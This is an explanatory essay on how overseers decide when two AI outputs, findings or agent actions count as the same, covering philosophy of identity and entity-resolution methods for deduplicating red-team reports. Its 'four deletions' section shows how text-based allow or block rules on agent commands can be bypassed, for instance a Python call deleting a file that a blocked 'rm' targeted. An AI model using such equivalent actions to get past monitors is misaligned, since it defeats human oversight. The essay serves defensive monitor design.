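# Deciding when two AI outputs or actions count as the same for oversight

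## What it means for two records to be the same

People who oversee AI systems spend much of their time deciding whether two records are the same. A record is a single item, such as an answer, a report, a transcript or a logged action. A criterion of sameness is the rule for counting two records as one. It might require, for example, that they have the same text, meaning, effect, cause or fix. Two records often meet one criterion but not another, so an overseer's choice of criterion affects how many problems a system appears to have and which of its actions a person reviews a second time.

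In grading, the difficulty is often that the same answer can be written in different ways. A grader, which may be a program or another model, compares a model's answer with a reference answer recorded as correct. If the reference answer is 1/2 and the model writes 0.5, a program that compares characters marks the model wrong, while one that compares numbers marks it right.

Deciding whether two records are the same is harder in red-teaming, where people or models attack a system and report its weaknesses. Each report is a finding, meaning one claim that something is wrong, before anyone has checked whether it repeats another. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) scores an automated red-teamer partly by its discovery rate, the number of unique validated vulnerabilities it finds per unit of time. An attacker that finds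 one weakness and rewords the prompt fifty times could be credited with one vulnerability or fifty, depending on what "unique" means.

Engineers who sort failures want to know whether a hundred bad transcripts have one root cause or thirty. Whoever monitors an agent, a model that acts through tools such as a command line, has to decide whether its next action is one that somebody has already approved or forbidden.

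Identifying duplicates can take considerable work even where people agree on the criterion. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux kernel project, complained that duplicate reports were swamping its private security list. Several researchers were running the same AI tools on the same code and filing the same bugs without being able to see one another's reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*. That month Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, drafted a rule for the kernel's guidelines that anyone who finds a bug with AI help must treat it as public, because such bugs surface with many researchers at once, often on the same day. The project rewrote its guidelines later in the year and kept that premise. Rudra (2026), in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*,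 reports that the fix goes out on public lists and the code that triggers the bug goes privately to the maintainers. The project thus decides whether to keep a bug secret based on whether others are likely to have found the same one, since secrecy protects users only while nobody else has found it.

### Kinds and instances

Some disagreements about sameness are disagreements about what to count. Liebesman's *Types and Tokens* gives the example of a note that reads "Remember: homework, homework, homework!" The note has two words if repeated words are counted once, and four if every occurrence is counted. Philosophers call the kind a type and the instance a token. The terms come from C. S. Peirce, who observed in 1906 that a printed page has about twenty occurrences of "the" although English has only one such word.

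The same ambiguity about what to count arises in oversight. Suppose a model invents a legal citation on Monday and another on Tuesday. If two reviewers report the Monday case and one reports the Tuesday case, there are three records, two events and one kind of failure. Someone working out how many clients received bad advice should count events, while someone deciding what to repair should count kinds. Entity resolution methods, which group records that refer to the same thing, can be used for either purpose once someone has specified whether the "thing" is the event or the kind. Liebesman notes that a language could have separate words for word types and word tokens, which would remove the ambiguity for its speakers. In English, "failure", "attack" and "bug" can each refer to an event or a kind.

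### The same what?

The philosopher Peter Geach thought this need for a further noun applied to every judgment of sameness. In a passage quoted in Perry (1978), *Relative Identity and Number*, he maintains that it makes no sense to judge whether x and y are "the same" unless one adds or understands a general term, as in "the same F". He calls whatever then settles the judgment a "criterion of identity". Noonan (2015), in *Relative Identity*, expresses the missing term as a question, "the same what?"

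Geach thought he was extending to identity Gottlob Frege's point about number, that "this is one" means nothing until we add a noun. In *Identity and Cardinality*, William Alston and Jonathan Bennett explain why the two claims are linked. If x is not y, then x and y are two, and it would be odd if "x and y are two" needed a noun but "x is not y" did not. Alston and Bennett accept the link but reject both claims.

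Geach also held the bolder thesis of relative identity, that x and y can be the same F but different Gs. For example, a woman who flies out on Monday and back on Friday is one person, but the airline counts two passengers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relative Identity* (2002) disputes this example, arguing that a passenger is only a person who stands in some relation to a flight, and that how airlines count passengers "is their business, not logic's". In another of Geach's examples, two men with the same surname are "the same surman", which looks like a similarity phrased as an identity.

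A more serious objection concerns Leibniz's Law, the principle that identical things share every property. Suppose x and y are the same F, and "same F" obeys the law. Since x is the same G as itself, y must also be the same G as x, so the two cannot be different Gs. Defenders of relative identity mostly reply that "same F" obeys only a restricted version of the law.

Overseers can leave that dispute open. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, one can hold that "the same" needs a completing noun without accepting relative identity, and this more modest claim is enough for practical purposes. Engineers have reached it in a different way. In *Entity Resolution in Practice*, Pavani, Aluri and colleagues (2026), who build record-matching software at Walmart, call what counts as a match a "business decision". Two tenants of a food court may share a phone number and still be different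 restaurants. Two branches of a chain are one brand and two locations, and the software can't determine from the data which of these its users want to count.

### Four deletions

Suppose an agent runs four times from the same starting state, with a folder of logs in front of it.

- **Shell deletion:** it runs `rm logs/0412.txt`.
- **Python deletion:** it runs `os.remove("logs/0412.txt")`.
- **Move:** it runs `mv logs/0412.txt nightly/`, and a scheduled job empties that folder at midnight.
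- **Other-file deletion:** it runs `rm logs/0413.txt`.

Suppose too that its written reasoning gives the same aim each time, to clear out old logs.

| Criterion of sameness | Groups |
|---|---|
| Same text, give or take one character | shell deletion with other-file deletion; Python deletion; move |
| Same immediate effect | shell deletion with Python deletion; move; other-file deletion |
| Same eventual effect | shell deletion with Python deletion and move; other-file deletion |
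| Same intention | all four together |

Comparing text takes little compute, but it works badly here. It groups two commands that delete different files and separates two that delete the same file. If a person has approved `rm logs/0412.txt` and the system allows any command with similar text, `rm logs/0413.txt` also runs, though nobody considered deleting that file. If a person has instead forbidden `rm logs/0412.txt`, a Python call that deletes the same file gets past the block.

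Whether to compare immediate or eventual effects depends on who is comparing the records. At six in the evening, an engineer can still recover the file from the nightly folder, so to them the move is a different action. An auditor who arrives the next morning finds the file missing in all three cases.

Intention is the least settled of the criteria, because the command does not show it. If the agent's reasoning before the move was that people should have until midnight to object, the move arguably does not belong in the group. If the agent wrote `0413` when it meant `0412`, the deletion of the other file shares even the narrow aim of removing `0412`. These judgments depend heavily on how finely one describes the aim, and theories of action differ on that. The agent's stated reasoning may also be poor evidence of its aim.

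Restricted versions of Leibniz's Law provide a way to choose among criteria. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a property "spreads" through a group if, whenever one member has it, they all do. Suppose two whole numbers count as the same when their difference is a multiple of 3. Then 2 and 11 are the same, but evenness does not spread, since 2 is even and 11 is odd. Among the deletions with the same eventual effect, "the file will be gone tomorrow" spreads, but "nobody can recover the file tonight" does not. An overseer can therefore start with what one examined record is supposed to show about the rest, and ask whether that property spreads. A maintainer who closes ten bug reports after one fix is assuming that "this fix cures it" spreads through all ten, which similar wording in the reports does not guarantee.

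### Why "similar enough" does not form groups

Counting distinct findings requires an equivalence relation, which is a relation that is reflexive (every record is the same as itself), symmetric (if A is the same as B, then B is the same as A) and transitive (if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C). Such a relation places each record in exactly one group, so the number of groups is the number of distinct findings.

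"Same eventual effect" is an equivalence relation, but "same text, give or take one character" is not, because it isn't transitive. The command `rm logs/0412.txt` differs by one character from `rm logs/0413.txt`, which differs by one character from `rm logs/0513.txt`, but the first and last differ by two.

More refined measures of similarity have the same defect. A matcher is any procedure that returns a verdict on whether two records are the same. One common design turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and takes the cosine of the angle between two vectors. A cosine of 1 means that they point the same way and 0 means that they stand at right angles. The matcher then declares a match above some threshold, say 0.9. Schubert (2021), in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, derived the tightest possible lower bound on the similarity of A and C when one knows only how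 similar each is to B:

$$\text{sim}(A,C) \ge \text{sim}(A,B)\cdot\text{sim}(B,C) - \sqrt{(1-\text{sim}(A,B)^2)(1-\text{sim}(B,C)^2)}$$

With both known similarities at 0.9, the similarity of A and C can be as low as 0.81 − 0.19 = 0.62. A cosine of 0.9 is an angle of about 26 degrees, and two such turns in the same direction add up to about 52 degrees, whose cosine is 0.62. If the two turns cancel instead, A and C point in exactly the same direction and their similarity is 1. A third link can lower the similarity of the two ends to 0.22, and a fourth can take it below zero. A stricter threshold only slows this decline. At 0.975, two links can lower the similarity to about 0.9, and a third can lower it to 0.78.

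The failure is easy to overlook because transitivity saves so much labour. *In-context Clustering-based Entity Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) sets out the two usual shortcuts, which avoid comparing A with C directly. If A matches B, then A is taken to match C when B does, and to differ from C when B does. These shortcuts are safe only with a matcher that *TransClean* (2025) would call transitively consistent, meaning that it would have returned the inferred verdict itself. With any other matcher, one mistake leads to more. *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?* (2026) traces both wrongly joined pairs and wrongly separated pairs to a single wrong "same" verdict.

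Pavani and colleagues describe three restaurant listings. One is for Sakura Sushi in Portland and another is for Sakura Sushi in Seattle, each with its own phone number and address. The third has only the name. It contradicts neither of the others, so a matcher labels it the same as both, and software that chains matches together merges the two restaurants without comparing them. A vague incident report ("the agent deleted a file it needed") could link two unrelated incidents in the same way.

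This problem is related to the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap and traditionally credited to Eubulides in the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding one grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, so a million grains do not make a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) explains that the paradox requires a series in which neighbours differ only slightly, and a term that is true of the first item and false of the last but seems to tolerate small differences. "The same attack as the original" is such a term. If someone rewrites an attack prompt one word at a time, each version seems to be the same attack as the one before, though the last may have nothing in common with the first.

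Philosophers disagree about where the reasoning goes wrong. Epistemicists hold that a sharp boundary exists but that nobody can know where it lies, which is little help to someone sorting findings. Supervaluationists hold that a statement about borderline cases is true only if it is true on every acceptable way of drawing the line. A team can apply this idea by counting its findings under several reasonable cut-offs and relying on what holds under all of them. For example, it may be able to report "at least twelve distinct weaknesses" with confidence even when nobody can say whether the number is twelve or fifteen.

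Another remedy is to compare every record with a fixed original instead of its nearest neighbour. This limits drift, since two records that each score 0.9 against the original cannot score below 0.62 against each other. But the groups then depend on which records serve as originals, and a record may be close to two of them.

### False merges, false splits and granularity

A false merge treats two different things as one, and a false split treats one thing as two or more. Whether a decision counts as either error depends on the criterion for sameness. For the auditor who cares about eventual effect, grouping the shell deletion with the other-file deletion is a false merge, and listing the move separately is a false split. Both decisions would be correct if the criterion were near-identical text.

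*How to Evaluate Entity Resolution Systems* (2024) measures false merging by counting, for each record, the other records in its assigned group that do not belong with it. If a group of five holds three reports of one bug and two of another, each of the three scores 2 and each of the two scores 3. False splits need their own measure, because a single overall score can hide whether a system wrongly merges records or wrongly splits them. *A precision-driven evaluation protocol for author name disambiguation* (2026) makes this point about software that groups papers by author, noting that two systems may have similar scores even though one lumps different people together and the other scatters one person's papers across many small groups.

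A false merge tends to hide a risk, because someone examines or fixes one problem and closes the other along with it. A false split counts one problem several times, which tends to make the risk look larger than it is.

A grouping can be correct and still have the wrong granularity, meaning that it divides records too finely or too coarsely for its use. "Deletes files" and "deletes log files" can both be correct groupings, though the first is coarser. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a security vendor's test of how consistently models find bugs, ran identical scans five times and counted two findings from one model on one task as the same if they had the same vulnerability type, file and line. Of the 161 findings that matched nothing on the vendor's reference list, 80 appeared in only one of the five runs. The benchmark treats this as unreliability in the models, and much of it probably is.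 But if a model places one flaw on line 40 in the first run and line 41 in the second, this criterion counts two findings, so some of the 80 may be false splits.

*All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025) describes an automated bug-finding system that starts with a similarly narrow criterion, treating two crashes as the same if they occur at the same file and line. Because one vulnerability can cause crashes at different locations, three language models then compare the crash reports, and the system merges two reports when at least two of the models judge them redundant.

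Some records contain too much to compare as a single unit. A model that hunts for vulnerabilities may put several causes into one report, which would then belong in several groups, but an equivalence relation puts each record in exactly one. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) therefore split bundled reports into single claims before comparing anything, and linked each claim to its original report.

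## How records are matched and grouped

Entity resolution software puts records into a common form, picks out the pairs worth comparing, scores each pair and combines the matching pairs into groups. People then check a sample of the result. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2020) also describes building a single representative record for each group, which many systems need.

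Suppose a team receives 1,000 bug reports about 500 flaws, two reports for each, and does not know which reports describe the same flaw. The reports form 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs, of which 500 are true matches and 499,000 are not.

### Standardising and blocking

Standardising means breaking each record into the same set of fields and writing each field in the same format. Binette and Steorts use the example "John Smith lives at 23 Main St W. in Durham, N.C." Software drops words such as "lives" and "at", then stores the house number, street, town and state separately, with "St W." expanded to "Street West". For a bug report, the fields might be the file, function, version and type of flaw.

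Unless records are standardised before they are compared, trivial differences keep otherwise identical records apart. *CMASS* (2026), a test suite for search agents, lists the twenty largest sets of exact duplicates in its collection of web pages. Two of those sets contain the same visible text and differ by a single whitespace byte. But standardising can go too far. A rule that replaces every number with a placeholder would make the commands that delete `0412.txt` and `0413.txt` identical.

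The next step, blocking, avoids comparing every pair, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of records. In 1959, Howard Newcombe and colleagues built the first automatic matching system to link 34,138 birth records to 114,471 marriage records. That made 3.9 billion possible pairs, and their computer linked about ten records a minute. So they compared two records only if the family names had the same Soundex code, which represents how a name sounds. "Ayad" and "Ayot", for example, both become A300. Binette and Steorts report that the system found about 98.3% of the true matches, and that about 0.7% of its links were wrong.

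If blocking separates two matching records, no later step compares them. How many matches are lost this way depends on the data. *TransClean* started with 174,000 artificial company records, which form about 15 billion pairs. Simple rules based on shared words cut these to 1.44 million pairs and kept 96.1% of the true matches. On camera listings from 24 websites, a similar rule kept only 83.4%. Pavani and colleagues recommend combining several ways of finding candidates. A search for similar embeddings can miss two records that share an identifier but are worded differently, while an index of identifiers finds them.

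### Weighing the evidence for a match

Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter turned Newcombe's approach into a general theory in 1969, and most statistical record matching still builds on it. The theory gives each field two probabilities. The m-probability is the chance that the field agrees when two records match, which is below 1 because people make mistakes and describe things differently. The u-probability is the chance that it agrees when they don't match, which is above 0 because some values agree by coincidence. If some pairs are labelled, both can be estimated as simple proportions. *Assessing the accuracy of record linkages with Markov chain based Monte Carlo* (2019) estimates u as the share of non-matching pairs whose values agree. Without labels, software can estimate both with an algorithm that alternates between estimating which pairs match and updating the probabilities.

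If a field agrees, the odds of a match are multiplied by m/u. If it disagrees, they are multiplied by (1 − m)/(1 − u). The starting odds come from the share of all pairs that match, which Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to matching software from the UK Ministry of Justice, calls λ. For two agreeing fields:

$$\frac{P(\text{match})}{P(\text{no match})} = \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\cdot\frac{m_1}{u_1}\cdot\frac{m_2}{u_2}$$

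Suppose the team compares the function that contains the flaw (m = 0.9, u = 0.01) and the type of flaw (m = 0.95, u = 0.2). Agreement on the function multiplies the odds of a match by 90, and agreement on the type multiplies them by 4.75, for a combined factor of 427.5. The starting odds are only 500 to 499,000, or 1 to 998, so the final odds are 427.5 to 998, and the probability of a match is about 30%.

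The expected numbers of pairs explain why two agreeing fields are not enough:

| What agrees | True matches | Non-matches | Probability of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function and type | 427.5 | 998 | 30% |
| Function only | 22.5 | 3,992 | 0.6% |
| Type only | 47.5 | 98,802 | 0.05% |
| Neither | 2.5 | 395,208 | under 0.001% |

About one non-matching pair in 500 agrees on both fields by chance, but there are so many non-matching pairs that these chance agreements outnumber the true matches by more than two to one. For an agreeing pair to have a 95% probability of being a true match, the team would need a third agreeing field with an m/u ratio of about 44.

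Blocking does not remove this problem. If the team compares only reports that name the same function, about 5,440 pairs remain and 50 of the 500 true matches are lost. The odds of a match among these pairs start at 450 matches to 4,990 non-matches. Agreement on the type of flaw then raises the probability to the same 30%, because the starting odds already include the evidence from the function.

Software usually works with logarithms, so the evidence from each field adds up to a single match weight. Fellegi and Sunter set two thresholds. The system links pairs above the upper one, rejects pairs below the lower one and sends the rest to a person. They proved that, for given limits on false links and missed links, no other rule sends fewer pairs to people. Where to put the thresholds depends on how serious each kind of error is.

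The usual way of combining fields assumes that they are independent given whether the records match. Bug reports often violate this assumption. If a function can contain only one type of flaw, two reports that agree on the function always agree on the type, so the second agreement adds no evidence of a match. The combined ratio is then 90 instead of 427.5, and the probability of a match falls to about 8%. Binette and Steorts cite work by Xu and colleagues, which found that modelling such dependence improved accuracy when the fields distinguished records poorly but made little difference when they distinguished them well.

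The model can also give more weight to agreement on rare values. Two records that share the name Xander are more likely to match than two that share the name John, and two reports that mention an obscure function are more likely to match than two that mention the login page. The weights can vary by class of bug for the same reason.

### What different matchers cost and miss

Exact hashing takes the least computation of any matching method. It turns each record into a short fingerprint and matches records whose fingerprints are identical. It needs one pass through the data and almost never merges two different texts. Its usual error is the false split, in which records that should match are kept separate. Binette and Steorts describe how Georgia required voter registrations to match other official records exactly, so a typing error could put a registration on hold.

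MinHash can match texts despite small edits. It breaks each text into overlapping runs of a few words, called shingles, and estimates the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of shingles two texts share divided by the number of distinct shingles across the two. "The agent deleted the log file" has four three-word shingles. Adding "old" before "log" produces five, two of which are also in the original. The two sentences have seven distinct shingles between them, so their similarity is 2/7, or about 0.29. One extra word can therefore lower the similarity of short reports considerably.

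To estimate the Jaccard similarity of two texts quickly, software assigns every shingle a number with a hash function and keeps the smallest number for each text. Every shingle in the combined set has the same chance of getting the smallest number, so the probability that the two texts have the same minimum equals their Jaccard similarity. Software repeats this with many hash functions and uses the share of matching minimums as its estimate. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) used 64 functions to clean a collection of Somali web pages, and gives a standard error of about 0.06 for texts whose true similarity is 0.5.

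Comparing all these signatures would still take too long, so software cuts each one into bands and compares two texts only if at least one whole band is identical. This is locality-sensitive hashing, a form of blocking. *RefinedGAW* (2026), a dataset of German academic web pages, used 14 bands of 8 numbers. Two texts with similarity *s* then become candidates with probability

$$1-(1-s^8)^{14}$$

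which is 5% at a similarity of 0.5, 56% at 0.7 and 92% at 0.8. The nominal threshold of 0.8 is thus a gradual slope. When *RefinedGAW* checked candidates that were not exact duplicates, only 19% to 67% of them truly reached 0.8, depending on which datasets it compared. Computing the exact similarity of each candidate pair removes the others, as *CMASS* does.

MinHash can flag several times as many duplicates as exact matching. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested both on 13,197 prompts from real users. Exact matching flagged 5.81% as duplicates, and MinHash flagged 31.32%. Even MinHash compares only wording, so it misses paraphrases and translations.

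Embeddings recover many of the duplicates that word matching misses. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues, 2022) tested this on twentieth-century newspaper articles, from a time when local papers reprinted and shortened the same agency stories. Scanning had added errors to the text, and 19% of the duplicate pairs in the test set had no run of ten words in common. The paper scored each method with the adjusted Rand index, on which a perfect grouping gets 100 and a random one about 0. Hashing scored 73.7, direct comparison of shared word runs 75.0, and an embedding model trained for the task 91.5. Adding a model that compared the most similar pairs side by side raised the score to 93.7. The embedding model processed ten million articles in under twelve hours on one graphics card, so the gain took little compute. It was trained to treat articles from the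 same original as duplicates, and a different definition would have required different training. Embeddings can also cause false merges by placing two reports close together because they use the same words about different files.

A language-model judge reads both records and decides whether they match, and it can follow a written definition of what counts as the same. Some judges instead test whether each text entails the other. Pavani and colleagues put the cost of their language model at about $450 per million pairs and its speed at about two seconds per pair. At those rates, comparing all 499,500 pairs in the bug-report example would cost about $225 and take more than eleven days if the model handled one pair at a time. Comparing only the 5,440 pairs that share the same function would cost about $2.50 and take three hours. Pavani and colleagues used the language model only to label training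 examples for a smaller matcher, which cost $12 per million pairs.

Language-model judges can also accept more false matches when they compare a new record with a larger group. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar*, showed models confirmed records of a French company and asked whether a new record belonged to it, changing only the number of confirmed records. With sixteen confirmed records instead of one, six open models accepted records of different but similarly named companies 13.5 to 32.3 percentage points more often, and Claude Sonnet 5's false-match rate rose from 0.5% to 24.5%. The open models became only slightly better at ranking true matches above false ones, so most of the change came from a lower standard for accepting a match. Repeating one record sixteen times did not reproduce the effect, so a longer prompt cannot explain it.

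One false merge also made another more likely. When Han and colleagues replaced one of four confirmed records with a record from another company, the model Qwen2.5-32B accepted a second record from that company 55.1% of the time, up from 30.8% without the replacement.

The effect of group size disappeared on Czech and Bulgarian records, where a single record with a full address already identified the company. Free-text bug reports are probably closer to the French records, since one report often doesn't establish what caused a flaw. When asked to divide a whole set of records into groups, the model made the opposite error and left records out of groups they belonged in. The best remedy in the study was a stricter threshold for joining a group, set with labelled examples. With five of the six open models, it found 1.3 to 2.1 times as many true pairs as showing the model only the first record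 of each group, with no detectable loss of precision.

### Turning pairs into groups

The simplest way to group records is to chain matches together, as the software that merged the two sushi restaurants did. Each group is a connected component, meaning that its records are linked by matches, either directly or through other records. The method is fast and common. For example, *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) uses it to remove near-duplicates from multilingual training data.

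In the bug-report example, suppose a matcher finds all 500 true matches and wrongly links only 0.1% of the non-matching pairs. That is 499 false links. Each link touches two flaws, so a flaw has about two false links on average. If the errors are independent, they connect the flaws at random. Let *S* be the share of flaws that end up in the largest group. A flaw stays out of that group only if none of its links leads there, which happens with probability $e^{-2S}$. Therefore

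$$S = 1-e^{-2S}$$

and *S* is about 0.80. Roughly 400 of the 500 flaws end up in one group, and the team counts about 80 distinct flaws.

The collapse begins once flaws average more than one false link each, which happens here at an error rate of 0.05%. Larger batches make it worse, because non-matching pairs increase faster than reports. With 2,000 reports of 1,000 flaws, the same 0.1% error rate would put about 98% of the flaws into one group.

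Real errors are seldom independent. If the false links all fall among a few similar flaws, they affect only the groups for those flaws. But a few vague reports can link many groups together even when the average error rate is low. *TransClean* measured this effect on its company records. With one matcher, 85.86% of the linked pairs were true matches. Counting every pair of records connected by a chain of links as a match reduced this pairwise precision to 0.02%. With a better matcher, it fell only from 97.69% to 87.48%.

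*TransClean* looks for false links by running the matcher on the pairs that a chain of links implies. If the matcher rejects many of them, some link in the chain is probably wrong, and the method cuts or checks the suspicious links. With 10,000 labelled pairs, it raised the weaker matcher's precision to 94.7%, but it also removed more than a third of the true matches.

Centre-based grouping prevents chains from forming. One version compares each new report with the first report of every existing group, in order, and adds it to the first group that matches. In the example, a rough calculation gives about 470 groups, the largest with perhaps half a dozen reports. The count is close to the true 500 even though about 200 reports would be in the wrong group. The method tends to produce false splits when a group's first report is incomplete, because later reports may match each other without matching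 it.

Correlation clustering uses all the verdicts together to choose the grouping that contradicts the fewest. Two flaws with two reports each have four pairs of reports between them. If the matcher wrongly links one of those pairs, merging the flaws would agree with one verdict and contradict the other three, so correlation clustering keeps them separate. With independent errors, it would recover almost all 500 flaws. If every verdict is also equally likely to be wrong, the grouping it chooses is the maximum-likelihood one, which makes the observed verdicts most probable. The method needs many more verdicts, though, and finding the best grouping is computationally hard, so software usually approximates it. It also doesn't help when two flaws look so alike that the matcher links all four pairs.

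Verified merging is a compromise. Pavani and colleagues first attach each record to its best match without following chains. When a link connects two of the resulting groups, the system selects up to three typical records from each group and compares each one with those from the other group. If the matcher rejects any pair, the groups stay separate. Because the check uses the same matcher as the original links, it catches random errors better than systematic ones.

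### A comparison on six datasets

Pavani and colleagues tested these methods on six public datasets, ranging from 864 to five million records. A language model labelled pairs from a written specification, and the team trained smaller matchers on at most 10,000 records per dataset. No company, paper or other entity appeared in both the training and test data.

Three kinds of matcher were trained on each dataset, and the best was kept. A neural network that compares fields performed best on three datasets, and a method based on decision trees performed best on the other three. A network that also used links between records was never the best, though it might have done better with more labels. On the restaurant data, the baseline matcher produced groups with a purity of 51.6%, meaning that about half the records belonged to the most common restaurant in their group. Fixed rules that set stricter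 thresholds for incomplete records and blocked matches when identifying fields conflicted raised purity to 84.4%.

The team then compared three grouping methods by their pairwise F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of pairwise precision and recall. Precision is the share of pairs a method grouped together that belong together, and recall is the share of pairs that belong together that the method grouped together. F1 is low if either one is low.

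| Dataset | Records | Centre-based | Connected components | Verified merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 864 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Cora (citations) | 1,879 | 0.321 | 0.885 | 0.876 |
| Geographic settlements | 3,054 | 0.889 | 0.771 | 0.972 |
| DBLP-Scholar (citations) | 66,879 | 0.424 | 0.371 | 0.477 |
| MusicBrainz (songs) | 193,750 | 0.540 | 0.000 | 0.277 |
| NCV (structured records) | 5,000,000 | 0.667 | 0.002 | 0.667 |

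Connected components failed almost completely on the two largest datasets. On Cora, where a paper may have dozens of differently worded citations, they did much better than centre-based grouping because chains of matches joined citations that did not match directly. Verified merging scored best or tied for best on four datasets, but it did badly on MusicBrainz, where only about half the pairs that centre-based grouping placed together were correct.

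High precision before chaining is weak protection if the remaining errors join large groups. Pavani and colleagues suggest that following chains is safe when baseline precision is above 0.9, but on their settlement data, centre-based grouping had a precision of 0.994 and connected components still lowered F1 from 0.889 to 0.771. The study used one random seed and reported no margins of error, so small differences in the table may not be meaningful.

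### What one wrong answer costs

The damage from an error also depends on the order in which a system compares records. *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?* analyses systems that skip any comparison whose result follows from earlier answers. Suppose eight records all describe the same thing. If every answer is correct, the system needs only seven comparisons to link them all. A wrong "different" answer breaks one of those links and splits the records into two groups. This wrongly separates seven pairs if one group is a single record, and sixteen if each group has four.

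When errors are rare and independent, the expected damage per wrong answer, as a multiple of the damage when every pair is compared, equals the average number of branches between two records in the comparison tree. A system can keep this number below two by first comparing one record, the pivot, with all the others. If it compares pairs in random order, the number grows roughly with the cube root of the number of records. Comparing the most similar pairs first can make the number much higher. If the records differ along a single dimension, like successive rewrites of one prompt, the tree becomes a long chain, and the average for 100 records is about 34.

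A simulation tested higher error rates on 100 records of the same thing. When 10% of answers were wrong, starting with a pivot wrongly separated 17.4% of pairs on average, compared with 45.8% for a random order. When 1% of answers were wrong, the figures were 1.9% and 8.2%.

The ranking of the methods changed when the errors came from a real model. The study had a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, compare 62,423 pairs of citations to the same paper in the Cora dataset, and it got 6.6% of them wrong. For each wrong answer, comparing the most similar pairs first produced 0.85 wrong pairs in the final grouping, the pivot method produced 1.23, and a random order produced 2.31. Comparing the most similar pairs first did best because the model rarely made mistakes on very similar citations, and the method relied mainly on those. When the same number of errors was spread evenly across the pairs,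 its figure rose to 3.48, against 1.73 for the pivot method. Starting with similar pairs is therefore a good choice only if the matcher is more accurate on them, which a team can check with labelled examples.

A single false merge, by contrast, affects only the two groups it joins, however many others exist. This applies to one error at a time, so it doesn't limit the damage for the team with 1,000 bug reports, whose 499 false links connect to one another.

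### Scoring a grouping

Pairwise scores weight large groups heavily because a group of 100 records contains 4,950 pairs, while a group of two contains one.

- **Adjusted Rand index:** this compares the number of pairs correctly placed together, *T*, with the number expected by chance, *E*. If the system places *P* pairs together, *Q* pairs truly belong together and there are *N* pairs in all, then *E* = *PQ*/*N* and the index is (*T* − *E*) / ((*P* + *Q*)/2 − *E*).
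- **B-cubed:** for each record, precision is the share of its assigned group that belongs with it, and recall is the share of its true group that ended up in its assigned group. Both counts include the record itself. The usual version averages over records, while *How to Evaluate Entity Resolution Systems* gives each true group equal weight.
- **Homogeneity and completeness:** homogeneity measures how far knowing a record's assigned group removes uncertainty about its true group, and completeness measures the reverse. In terms of entropy *H*, with true groups *C* and assigned groups *K*, they are 1 − *H*(*C*|*K*)/*H*(*C*) and 1 − *H*(*K*|*C*)/*H*(*K*). Their harmonic mean is the V-measure.

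These scores can rank the same two groupings in opposite orders. Suppose there are twelve reports, six about flaw A and two each about flaws B, C and D. One system splits the reports of A into two groups of three and groups the rest correctly. Another keeps the reports of A together but puts all the reports of B, C and D into one group.

| Score | Splits A | Lumps B, C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise precision, recall | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.60, 1.00 |
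| Pairwise F1 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Adjusted Rand index | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| B-cubed precision, recall | 1.00, 0.75 | 0.67, 1.00 |
| B-cubed F1 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Homogeneity, completeness | 1.00, 0.78 | 0.56, 1.00 |
| V-measure | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Flaws counted (true number: 4) | 5 | 2 |

The lumping system has the better pairwise F1 and adjusted Rand index, because flaw A accounts for 15 of the 18 true pairs and the system keeps all of them. But it hides two of the four flaws. The system that splits A has the better B-cubed F1 and V-measure, and is the better choice for a team that wants to know how many flaws exist.

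Published scores can also disagree because they cover different records. On the settlement data, Pavani and colleagues report that connected components lowered pairwise F1 but raised the adjusted Rand index from 0.804 to 0.831. Their restaurant results suggest caution in comparing the two scores, because all three methods have a perfect F1 there but an adjusted Rand index of only 0.900. If both scores covered every pair, a perfect F1 would mean a perfect grouping and an index of 1, so they must cover different sets of pairs.

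To calculate any of these scores, someone has to establish which records truly belong together. Statistics Canada has staff inspect a random sample of pairs, and two people may review the same pair. *How to Evaluate Entity Resolution Systems* recommends sampling individual records instead and finding every other record that belongs with each one. In a database of about a million records, finding one complete group of ten identifies 45 matching pairs and rules out about ten million other pairs.

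The sample should come from the full collection, because small test sets make precision look too high. If the team with 1,000 bug reports tried its matcher on 100 reports of 50 flaws, it would expect about 5 false links alongside 50 true ones, a precision of 91%. On the full batch, the same matcher makes 499 false links alongside 500 true ones, so its precision is 50%.

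## When two sentences mean the same

Grouping answers by meaning requires a definition of "same meaning" that a program can apply. The usual definition relies on entailment. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and two sentences mean the same if each entails the other. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) uses this test to group the answers a language model gives when asked the same question repeatedly. "The capital of France is Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" entail each other, so they go in one group.

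The test's result depends on the question being answered. As an answer to "What is the capital of France?", "Paris" means the same as "The capital of France is Paris." Without the question, "Paris" is not a statement and entails nothing, so Kuhn and colleagues attach the question to each answer before a classifier compares them.

Sentences can be alike in other ways without entailing each other. "Paris is the capital of France" and "Berlin is the capital of France" share a topic and all but one word, yet they contradict each other. *BALAR* (Echarghaoui, Wu and Fox, 2026) rejected a benchmark's usual score because it only counts shared characters, so a random scramble of the correct answer's letters would get full marks. Two sentences can also have the same truth value without meaning the same thing. "Paris is the capital of France" and "Rome is the capital of Italy" are both true, but if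 France moved its capital, only the first would become false.

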